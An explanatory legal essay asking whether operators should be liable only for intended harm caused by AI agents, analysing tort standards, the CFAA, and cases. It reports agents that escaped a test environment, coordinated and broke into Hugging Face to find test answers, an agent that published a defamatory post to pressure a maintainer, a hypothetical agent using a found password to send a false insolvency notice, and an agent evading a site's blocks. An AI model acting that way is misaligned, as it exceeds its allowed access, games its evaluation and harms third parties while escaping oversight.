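# Should an Operator's Intent Matter When an AI Agent Causes Harm Nobody Asked For?

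## What is uninstructed harm, and who could be made to pay?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages or running code, without a person approving each step. California's attorney general used much the same definition in a November 2026 lawsuit, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A typical agent consists of a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) and tools such as a web browser, a mailbox and a command line. Somebody gives it a task in ordinary words. The model picks a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. This loop can run for minutes or days.

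The operator is the person or firm that launches the agent, sets its task and gives it access to accounts, files or money. The developer is the firm that builds the model or the agent product. A shop that rents an agent to answer its email is only an operator, while a laboratory that runs its own model is both operator and developer. The victim is whoever suffers the harm, often someone who has never dealt with the operator or the developer.

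Operators use AI agents so that they can state a goal and leave the steps to the agent. Some steps toward the goal would damage other people's property or reputation, and an agent may take them without being told to. Uninstructed harm is harm from an act that the operator neither ordered nor wanted, including an act the operator expressly forbade. It excludes harm from scam emails that a fraudster tells an agent to send, because the fraudster ordered that act.

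An AI agent cannot compensate the victim of a harm it causes, because it owns nothing and courts do not treat software as a person whom a victim can sue. That leaves the operator, the developer (whose liability as a maker of products follows separate rules), or both to pay. A rule that excuses operators therefore leaves victims to bear the loss unless the developer is liable.

A victim who wants money from an operator would normally sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs for which victims can claim compensation. The state prosecutes and punishes crimes, and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a tort victim usually needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The same act can be both a crime and a tort. A man who punches a stranger may be prosecuted for assault and sued separately for the dental bill. The distinction matters for any argument about intent because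 most people would find it deeply unjust to imprison someone for an honest accident, but making that person pay for the damage does not seem obviously so.

### The ladder of standards

Lawyers sort wrongs by the defendant's state of mind, using a ranked set of standards. Suppose an operator's agent collects prices from a rival shop's website and sends so many requests that the site goes down for a day. The crash could fall under any of these standards, depending on the operator's state of mind.

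| Standard | What the victim must show about the operator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It wanted the harm | The operator launches the agent in order to crash the site |
| Knowledge | It knew the harm was practically certain, whether or not it wanted it | The operator only wants the prices, but its engineer has told it that the site cannot survive the traffic |
| Recklessness | It knew of a serious and unjustified risk and went ahead | The agent crashed two similar sites last week, and the operator runs it again unchanged |
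| Negligence | It failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken | The operator never thought about traffic and set no limit |
| Strict liability | Nothing about care or state of mind; causing the harm is enough | The operator set a sensible limit, tested it and kept watch, and the site crashed anyway |

The rival loses a day's sales in every row of the table, but further down it has to prove less, and more operators have to pay. A reckless operator saw the danger, whereas a negligent one may never have noticed it and is liable because a reasonable person would have.

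Tort lawyers use "intent" to cover both purpose and knowledge, so an intent-based standard makes the operator liable only if it had one or the other. In cases of uninstructed harm, purpose is always missing, because by definition the operator did not want the harm. The operator will also rarely have knowledge, since that would require being practically certain that software whose steps it did not choose would cause a particular harm. Requiring intent therefore comes close to releasing operators from all liability for uninstructed harm. Someone may still want to defend that result, but it goes much further than the phrase "only if they meant it" suggests.

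### Three things called intent

People who argue about agents use the word "intent" for at least three things.

- **The operator's wish to cause harm.** The operator wants the victim to suffer the loss, or wants something that it knows will bring the loss about.
- **The operator's choice to launch the agent.** The operator means to start the thing running, with this task and this access. Except where someone has stolen an account or pressed the wrong button, this is present in every case.
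- **The agent's own apparent goal.** An observer reads it off the agent's behaviour: its steps fit together as a way of getting something. The word "apparent" matters here, because one can trace such a pattern in the logs without deciding whether software has a mind.

When an operator says, "I never intended this," and the victim answers, "You intended to run the agent," both can be telling the truth. An engineer who then testifies that the agent "did it on purpose" contradicts neither of them, because the engineer is describing the pattern in the logs.

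The dispute over operator liability is about whether a victim must prove that the operator wished to cause harm before the operator has to pay. Supporters of strict liability say it is enough that the operator chose to launch the agent and the agent then caused the harm. The agent's apparent goal may help show what went wrong, and some lawyers would attribute that goal to the operator, much as courts attribute an employee's wrong to an employer. But the agent's goal is not by itself evidence of what the operator wanted.

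### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack by prompting them to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI (2026) later explained that it had left off the filters that normally block such work, to see the models' full ability, and that it ran the test in what it called a highly isolated environment. OpenAI was therefore both developer and operator, and it had ordered hacking only inside the test.

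The agents got out, and OpenAI investigated afterwards, as did an outside team from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. Axios reported in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) that OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently, and that roughly 1,200 of them found one another on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and one agent began assigning jobs to the others. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in Fortune (2026).

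According to OpenAI, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution". Nothing in its account suggests that any employee wanted the agents to access Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face bore the immediate loss. It detected the intrusion and began to contain it before it knew whose agents were responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced stolen credentials, began replacing others more widely as a precaution, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. Staff worked around the clock. The company also advised users to replace their own access tokens, which left them with a little of the work. The disclosure doesn't say how much any of this cost. According to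 Xinhua, Hugging Face later said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI found that they had also used accounts on four other services.

The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million worth of computing power, but he did not sue, as TechSpot reported in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). The computing power was for developers and researchers to build security tools, so it would not have been compensation in the tort sense. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, Constantin reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026).

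Others did go to court, and they alleged different levels of culpability. Delangue had ruled out purpose. *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, in The Record, quotes him as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, instead alleged knowledge. Its suit, filed on 29 September, claimed that OpenAI employees or officers had caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of what one already suspects, and courts often treat it as equivalent to knowledge.

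Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging a lower level of fault, around recklessness and negligence. Smalley reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) that Bonta called the attack foreseeable because OpenAI had tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleged that the company had ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that agents were getting out. By his account, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, though it had disclosed 27 such incidents to the public. The importance of that number depends on when the incidents happened. An operator that has already seen its agents escape can hardly claim it never thought of the risk, but incidents after July would not show what OpenAI knew in July.

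OpenAI rejects both suits. It called LASST's case meritless, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026), and said that Bonta had singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI says the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, which helps its defense against negligence up to a point. TechSpot noted that some security researchers blamed human error in setting up the test environment. Both explanations could be true. A reasonable operator might be expected to plan for unknown flaws when the purpose of the test is to see whether the models can find them.

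LASST's suit shows how easily the meanings of "intent" can be confused. Besides its allegation about employees, the group alleged that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission. The wording makes sense because hacking statutes commonly require knowing or intentional access. But it describes the agents' apparent goal, and it could be true even if nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. LASST needs the separate allegation about employees to address OpenAI's own state of mind.

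Neither plaintiff is the company that the agents broke into. LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access, and says the incident diverted its work and resources. California wants court orders, penalties of $2,500 for each violation, and restitution. Both rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and California adds a claim of public nuisance. A law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025 already stops defendants in California from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, but it does not settle what level of fault a plaintiff has to prove.

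### The agent that attacked a maintainer

OpenAI is a large company with a security team, and it came forward within days of Hugging Face's disclosure. The operator in the next case was one anonymous person with a hobby project.

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account run by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered the project a small code improvement, and Shambaugh turned it down. Willison (2026) reported at the time that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The post ran to about 1,100 words and contained invented facts. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes it as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. Harm to his reputation is harder to value in money than the cost of rebuilding a server,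 but tort law has long compensated people for such harm.

The operator came forward in mid-February, still anonymous, and called the project a "social experiment", The Decoder reported in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. According to the operator's statement, which Shambaugh published, the agent's task was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator said they had also told the agent to blog often about its work, and that when it reported a comment, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". They described their supervision as "five to ten word replies". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. Between those denials, the statement says "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which looks like a slip for "did not", but nobody outside can check.

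The operator also shared the file that set the agent's character. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to let humans or AI intimidate it, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh thought the file remarkably tame, and it contained no instruction to harm anybody. The agent could edit the file, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the more combative lines were added.

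Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post on its own, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a human pretending to be one. He based his case for autonomy partly on the account's activity record. His earlier post, *Forensics and More Fallout* (2026), showed that the account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours in. Shambaugh was the victim, though he seems to have weighed the evidence on each side carefully.

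Taken at face value, the odds give a 25% chance that a person acted with purpose, either by ordering the post or by writing it while posing as an agent. A victim who had to show that purpose was more likely than not would lose. Shambaugh distinguished two versions of the remaining 75%, where nobody ordered or wrote the post. In one, the operator wrote the combative lines, and the attack was a "predictable (even if unintended) consequence" of doing so, which is close to a textbook description of negligence. In the other, the agent developed its character gradually by rewriting its own file, and a victim would have to argue that leaving a self-editing agent with almost no supervision was itself careless. Under strict liability, the difference between the versions would not matter.

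The operator's state of mind also changed over time. Before the post appeared, the operator may have had no idea that the agent would do such a thing. Afterwards the agent reported the angry reactions, and the operator, by their own account, replied only "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the post stayed up even after the agent had published an apology. However one describes the operator's conduct on the first day, by the sixth they knew what had happened and had chosen to let the agent keep running and the post stay up.

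### The invoice agent

An invented case can avoid the distractions of the two real ones. OpenAI had ordered hacking of a sort, and nobody can verify what MJ Rathbun's operator did.

A five-person firm tells an AI agent to collect its overdue invoices, politely and lawfully, and checks on the agent once a week. On day four, the agent finds a password in an old email and uses it to enter a debtor's customer portal. From there it sends the debtor's clients a false notice that the debtor is insolvent. Some clients take their business elsewhere, and the debtor loses $60,000 in orders.

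The firm chose to launch the agent, whose apparent goal was to get the invoices paid, presumably by putting pressure on the debtor. The firm did not want to cause harm. It had asked for polite and lawful conduct, and got neither. It also did not know that harm was practically certain or, on these facts, even see a serious risk of it, so it was not reckless. Negligence is arguable. The firm checked on the agent weekly, so nobody was due to look until day seven, and the agent had access to old correspondence containing a password. People who run small businesses may disagree with people who run security teams about whether a careful firm of five would have done better.

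The debtor did owe the firm money, but that debt is separate from the $60,000. If liability requires intent, the debtor bears the $60,000 loss unless it can recover from the agent's developer. Under strict liability, it can recover the loss from the firm, even if a court finds the firm's weekly check reasonable.

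## What if liability required proof of intent?

US judges often take their definition of intent from the Restatements, summaries of judge-made law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 8A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), people intend a result if they desire it or believe it is substantially certain to follow. Section 1 of the *Restatement (Third)* keeps both tests and calls them purpose and knowledge. A man who blows up an aircraft to collect the insurance on its cargo intends the passengers' deaths, even if he regrets them. The law treats him "as if he had in fact desired to produce the result", a line from the older Restatement that Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin quote in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024).

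### The firm that runs a million tasks

The knowledge route seems to apply to any operator that is big enough. If one agent task in 100,000 harms a stranger, a firm that runs a million tasks a year should expect about ten harms a year. At least one is almost certain, with a probability of 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000, or about 99.995%.

Even so, the firm does not intend any of the ten harms. The commentary to the *Restatement (Third)* says the same of a landowner who builds a high-rise knowing that some workers will be hurt, and of a railway company that knows its trains will injure people over the years. Under the commentary, knowledge counts as intent only if the defendant is substantially certain of harming a particular victim, or someone in a small group in a limited area. Before any single task, the firm can be 99.999% confident that nothing bad will happen.

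Courts have good reason not to add up the risk across an operator's tasks. Suppose a small operator runs ten tasks a year, each with a 1% chance of harm. Each task is a thousand times as dangerous as one of the big firm's, yet the small operator has only a 9.6% chance of harming anyone that year. If courts added up the risk, they would treat the big firm as an intentional wrongdoer but not the small one. The big firm's knowledge of the odds still counts against it in a negligence case, because it can hardly claim it didn't foresee the harm.

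Past incidents bring an operator's general knowledge of the risk closer to knowledge that a particular run will cause harm, but they are much better evidence of recklessness. Some lawyers overstate what these incidents prove. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer interviewed in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), argued that agents have now broken into outside systems so often that another case would be "at a minimum knowing". But knowing that agents can break out is different from being practically certain that a particular run will. Past incidents would prove knowledge only if the same agent, on the same settings, had done the same damage nearly every time.

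### The hacking statute

Requiring proof of intent causes the most difficulty in hacking cases, because legislatures make intent part of the offence. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, "Hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in." The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, creates crimes and also lets victims sue over a violation, so prosecutors and private claimants both lose if an element is missing. The invoice agent's conduct fits nearly all of the Act's broadest offence, subsection (a)(2), which covers intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information.

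| Element | The invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Access to a computer | The agent logs in to the debtor's customer portal |
| A "protected" computer, which in practice means almost any machine on the internet | The portal is online |
| No authorisation | The debtor never agreed to the login |
| Information obtained | The agent finds out who the debtor's clients are |
| Intentional access | Only the agent picked this step, and nobody at the firm knew of it |

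The Hugging Face breach has the same gap in the last row. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident. Johnson quoted him as saying the result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) also had no doubt that a human who knowingly broke in the same way would be committing a crime.

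If prosecutors cannot prove the operator's intent, they cannot charge the software instead. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reported a federal appeals ruling under the headline "Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law. But You Might." Under the Justice Department guidance that Johnson cites, prosecutors seeking to convict a person must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, why it was unauthorised. An operator who first reads the logs three days later did not have that knowledge at the time. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" for these hacks under the current statute.

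Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, are more hopeful. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they argue that the recklessness standard in subsection (a)(5)(B) could reach a company that switches off a hacking model's safeguards and leaves it a path to outside networks. But the wording counts against this, because the offence consists of intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causing damage. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but someone must still have intended the access. Subsection (a)(5)(C) requires no particular state of mind about the damage, but it also requires intentional access. Subsection (a)(5)(A) doesn't require access, but it does require a person to cause damage intentionally, which is no easier to prove.

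The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limit. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across university and military networks and crashed many of the machines. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 even though he had not meant to crash anything, because the statute required intent only for the access, and he had written the program to get into computers without permission. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that damaged a car's system, and Porsche had meant to send the update. Morris and Porsche both intended the access but not the damage, whereas the invoice firm did not intend the access either.

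An operator that has been warned is in a different position. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on websites for its users. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*, a district judge found "strong evidence" of a CFAA violation because Perplexity kept accessing Amazon's systems after a cease-and-desist letter and evaded Amazon's attempts to block it. The appeals court paused the judge's order during the appeal. Whatever the right legal answer, people at Perplexity knew which site the agent was entering and that its owner objected.

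The CFAA would be a poor remedy for the invoice debtor even if intent were no obstacle. Its definition of loss covers the cost of responding to a break-in and revenue lost through an interruption of service, but the debtor lost its $60,000 in orders because clients believed a false notice. British law may also have a gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can do real cyber harm should be an offence, since Parliament did not have such systems in mind when it passed the relevant Act in 1990.

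### Could nobody be liable?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Stanciuc (2026) relayed the remark from Bloomberg in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The warning looks sound for criminal liability. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that some legal experts expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden, partly because there is no evidence that anyone designed the models to hack into other networks. Victims have a better chance with a civil suit, since they can sue in negligence without proving intent. A civil suit may still fail if the operator was careful and the product had no defect.

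Ohm took a similar position before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, at a hearing on "rogue AI". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Ohm thought victims might already have claims in negligence and product liability, and that laws against unfair or deceptive practices might also apply. The difficulty was with criminal statutes that require proof of human intent. Ohm still wanted new legislation, because otherwise "we are going to have a lot of confusing case law".

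Ohm asked Congress for strict liability in the worst cases. Liu lists these as physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, mentions only serious physical injury and death. On either account, strict liability would not help the invoice debtor, who lost only money. LaCasse also reports a proposal to amend the CFAA so that people could sue developers and deployers when an agent carries out a cyberattack. The CFAA already allows civil suits, so the useful change would be to stop requiring that a human intended the access.

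### Torts that need an intended act but no wish to harm

Some intentional torts require no ill will. Trespass to land requires only that the defendant meant to enter. A logger who fells a neighbour's trees, mistakenly believing they are his own, is liable because he meant to be on that land. If a driver skids through the neighbour's fence, he did not mean to enter, so the neighbour will normally have to prove negligence. Trespass to chattels, which courts have applied to computers, also requires deliberate interference, and in California the owner must show harm to the system or its functioning too.

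An operator of an AI agent could resemble either the driver or the logger. The invoice firm meant to launch its agent, and the victim will say that this was the intended act. But trespass law requires intent to enter, and the firm neither chose nor expected the entry into the portal, so it is more like the driver. Trespass law helps the victim more when the operator chose the destination and was wrong only about permission. A firm that sends an agent to copy prices from a site, mistakenly believing that the owner allows it, has intended the entry just as the logger did.

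### Supplying the missing intent

Ayres and Balkin argue that AI programs do not have intentions in the way that humans do, so a rule that requires intent may immunise whoever uses them. They propose two ways for courts to avoid this. A court can ascribe intent by presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can apply an objective standard, which compares people's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what they were thinking. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable care from those who design, maintain and implement the program. Where humans already face a stricter rule, the same rule would apply to the use of AI. They don't want anyone to reduce their legal duty by giving a person's job to a program.

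The two tools give different results for the invoice agent. Clients foreseeably leave a business they believe is insolvent, so a court could easily presume that the agent intended the lost orders. If the firm is responsible for that intent as the agent's principal (the party an agent acts for), it owes $60,000 no matter how sensible its weekly check was. Under the objective standard, it pays only if a careful business would have kept the old emails out of the agent's reach or checked the logs sooner. Ayres and Balkin prefer the objective standard for rules that require intent, which in effect would turn an intent rule into a negligence rule.

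Their defamation example shows how quickly agents have changed the facts. They wrote in 2024 that users should take reasonable steps to check a language model's output before publishing it. That works if a person reviews the output first. If MJ Rathbun's operator told the truth, nobody reviewed the attack on Shambaugh before the agent posted it, so any care had to come earlier, in the agent's instructions and access.

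In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay dispute the starting point of Ayres and Balkin's essay, which they cite as an example of the view that software cannot have intentions because it has no mind. They reply that courts have never needed to look into minds. Judges infer intent from conduct, hold a seller to a contract that he says he signed as a joke, and convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would therefore let courts treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people or firms behind the agent. They would not give the agent rights or blame it.

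They propose that a court decide when to do so by considering five factors: how much initiative the system takes, whether it keeps pursuing a goal past obstacles, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. They support the persistence factor with an experiment in which agents faced repeated failures. In fifty trials, no agent drifted from its goal, even when it gave up on carrying it out. In a second experiment, agents negotiated with each other in a hundred sessions and invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that nobody had given them. Both experiments were controlled tests that an AI coding agent built and ran with little human steering. The results are better evidence of what operators should expect from agents than evidence that agents have anything like a mind.

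A court applying these factors could well treat the invoice agent's false notice as intentional. The agent chose its own methods, went from sending polite emails to using a password it had no right to use, and worked in finance, which Gervais and Nay consider a high-risk setting. The reliance factor is weaker because, although the debtor's clients believed the notice, it came from the debtor's own portal, and nobody had designed the agent to win their trust. How well anyone could explain the agent's choice would depend on the logs, and perhaps on the developer.

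None of the five factors directly measures how well the firm supervised its agent. A firm that checked every hour could get the same answer as one that never checked. If the court then attributes the agent's conduct to the operator, the result is close to strict liability. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility among developers, deployers, integrators and users according to what each controlled, but give no formula for the shares. They do limit the consequences, since conduct that counts as intentional in tort need not count as intentional in criminal law.

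In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) make a related proposal that gives supervision a clearer place. They would have courts examine three observable features of an AI system after the harm: its goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. A graph of who influenced what then helps the court apportion blame among the humans. For the invoice agent, the safety architecture is the useful part, because a court could examine whether anything stopped the agent from trying passwords it came across and who could have added such a block. The foresight proxy is less reliable. If the agent's planning notes had predicted on day four that clients would leave, they would prove very little about what the firm foresaw, because nobody there was going to read them before day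 seven.

### The case for requiring intent

The best reasons for requiring intent come from criminal law. People can avoid punishment only if they can predict what will lead to it, and an operator cannot predict which steps an agent will take. Punishment should also fit what a person did, and five people who asked for polite emails do not deserve to be sentenced like burglars. US courts have made some of these principles binding. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* cites the rule that due process generally forbids criminal penalties "without proof of some form of personal blameworthiness", and adds that a corporation's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees.

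These reasons are weaker when the only question is who pays for the damage. But another argument for requiring intent, that fear of liability will deter people from doing useful things, does apply to civil cases. A US public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Some victims of false statements go without compensation so that other people will speak freely. A defender of operators could argue that the use of agents deserves similar protection, since a small business afraid of a ruinous judgment may never try an agent. Above the Law similarly argues that a test that goes wrong is not automatically criminal recklessness, since removing the guardrails is the industry's standard way to find out what a model can do.

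Ayres and Balkin answer that a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. That is true of the program, but the operator pays the damages and can be frightened. A better answer is that the defamation rule protects speech, which largely benefits the public, whereas the invoice firm keeps the money its agent collects and can weigh that gain against the risk. The comparison with defamation is stronger for safety tests, because other people benefit from what the developer learns.

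### Liability and not looking

An intent rule would reward ignorance. An operator who sees in the logs that the agent is trying old passwords may be liable for knowingly letting it continue, while one who never opens the logs is safe. MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent to respond without asking, would have been well protected on the day of the attack. A recklessness standard gives operators more reason to look into the risks. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments and every decision about guardrails, because a documented analysis can help defeat a claim of recklessness.

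The doctrine of wilful blindness would cover some operators who avoid learning what their agents do. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case, the Supreme Court required that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The defendant's subsidiary had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. An operator that turned off logging after a stranger complained of odd logins would probably meet both conditions. The invoice firm would not, because it suspected nothing and a weekly check is hardly a deliberate step to avoid finding out.

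Gervais and Nay would extend wilful blindness further. Since operators can stress-test agents, they argue, deliberately refusing to do so in a high-risk setting may support an inference of awareness. But most operators who skip testing are busy or trusting, and the Court made clear that recklessness and negligence are not enough. The big firm from the earlier example also falls outside the doctrine. It knows that one task in 100,000 goes wrong, so it does not believe that harm is highly probable in any particular task. The doctrine therefore covers only operators who suspect a problem and avoid confirming it.

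### Intent in Texas, recklessness in Congress

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, applies intent tests to those who develop or deploy AI systems. It forbids deploying a system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. An unequal effect on such a class is not enough by itself to prove that intent. For some other wrongs, such as infringing constitutional rights, the Act requires "sole intent". This test is even narrower than intent in tort because it excludes operators who had any other aim.

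Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and it would not apply to the invoice firm, whose aim was to get paid. The Act partly addresses the problem of not looking, because a defendant that discovers its own violation through testing can use that as a defence.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill would amend the CFAA to make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents. Reports differed on whether the senators had already introduced it. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to.

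For operators, the bill uses a recklessness standard. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described the plan as liability for "reckless deployment". In a fuller Chinese account, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, 葉 (2026) writes that operators would be liable if they know that their agent will recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. That wording mixes two standards, and a court would have to decide which one Congress meant. Knowing that an agent poses a serious risk is ordinary recklessness, but knowing that it will cause damage comes close to intent.

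News accounts disagree more sharply about the developer's liability. Roll Call, writing before the formal announcement, called it liability for reckless design. According to 葉, developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking when they knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it. Stanciuc also describes a failure to set reasonable limits. Both later accounts use the language of negligence, so that is the more likely standard. If so, the bill would be easier on operators than on developers. The invoice firm, which saw no serious risk, would not be liable, but the developer could be.

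### Where intent already matters

Even when a victim can win compensation without proving intent, intent already matters in several other ways, most obviously in criminal law. According to Just Security, most ordinary US criminal statutes require the defendant to have known the facts that made the conduct criminal. An operator could therefore owe damages for an agent's act without having committed a crime.

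A victim may also need to prove a guilty state of mind to win punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. The *Restatement (Second)* reserves them for an evil motive or reckless indifference to other people's rights. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and if the defendant is a company, that evidence must implicate an officer, director or managing agent. The invoice debtor might win $60,000 for negligence but fall far short of proving what punitive damages require.

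Requiring proof of intent can hurt the victim because liability policies usually exclude harm that the insured expected or intended. Standard wording defines this from the insured's standpoint, so the agent's apparent goal should not matter, and the false insolvency notice would probably still count as an accident for the firm. But under an intent-based standard, operators would be liable almost only for harm that their insurers could refuse to cover. A debtor who proved that the firm intended the harm might then hold a $60,000 judgment against five people without insurance to cover it.

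## What would reasonable care require of an operator?

Victims who cannot prove intent will usually sue for negligence. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, calls negligence the general default in American liability law, and it applies to both operators and developers. A negligence claim has five steps, and a victim who fails at any of them loses the case.

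| Step | What the debtor must show | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The firm had to take care against this sort of loss | Doubtful, because the debtor lost only money |
| Breach | The firm did less than a reasonable firm would have done | Arguable: it checked weekly and left a password within the agent's reach |
| Causation | Without that lapse, the loss would not have happened | Easy for the password, harder for the weekly check |
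| Foreseeable harm | The loss was the kind of harm that made the firm's conduct careless | Probably |
| Damage | It suffered a real loss | $60,000 in orders |

### The price of a daily log check

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York harbour, drifted against a tanker and sank. A tug's crew had adjusted the mooring lines, but the barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand held the barge's owner partly responsible. Under his test, a reasonable person takes a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

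Suppose the invoice firm considers checking the agent's logs every working day instead of once a week. Four extra checks a week, at $10 of staff time each, cost about $2,000 a year. Suppose also that each year there is a 5% chance of a $60,000 loss that daily checks would prevent. P × L is then 0.05 × $60,000, or $3,000, which is more than the $2,000 cost, so the firm should check daily. If the chance is only 2%, P × L falls to $1,200 and the weekly check is enough.

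No five-person firm knows whether its own figure is 5% or 2%, and juries rarely do the calculation. The formula is more useful for comparing precautions. The agent found the password and sent the notice on the same day, so a check that evening would have been too late to stop it. But the check would have let the firm send a correction on day five instead of day seven, which might have saved some of the orders. An attendant on the *Anna C* would have been useful in the same way, since he could have called for help after the collision and before the barge sank.

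If daily checks would have saved only half the orders, P × L is $1,500 even at the 5% chance, so the checks cost more than the expected loss they would prevent. Blocking the agent from old correspondence might have taken one hour of work, done once, and the agent would never have seen the password. The debtor should therefore base its case on the access the firm gave the agent and treat the weekly check as secondary.

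The same calculation implies that large operators should take more precautions. Software that stops an agent from trying passwords it finds costs about as much to write for ten thousand agents as for one, while the expected loss grows with each agent.

### Customary care when there is hardly a custom

Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but a defendant can follow it and still be negligent. The best-known example is another of Hand's cases, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm. Working radios would have warned the crews, but few tug owners supplied them. Hand held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device.

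Operators of agents have little settled practice to follow. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes the controls on two leading coding agents as of May 2026. Claude Code can require a person's approval before the agent edits a file, runs a command or contacts a network. Codex confines the agent to a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer) and has approval rules for riskier operations. Yao argues that such controls track technical risk and may miss legal risk. For example, an agent might need approval to run an unfamiliar command but not to tell a company's clients that the company is insolvent. A single permission granted at setup also gives an operator little control over an agent that runs for weeks.

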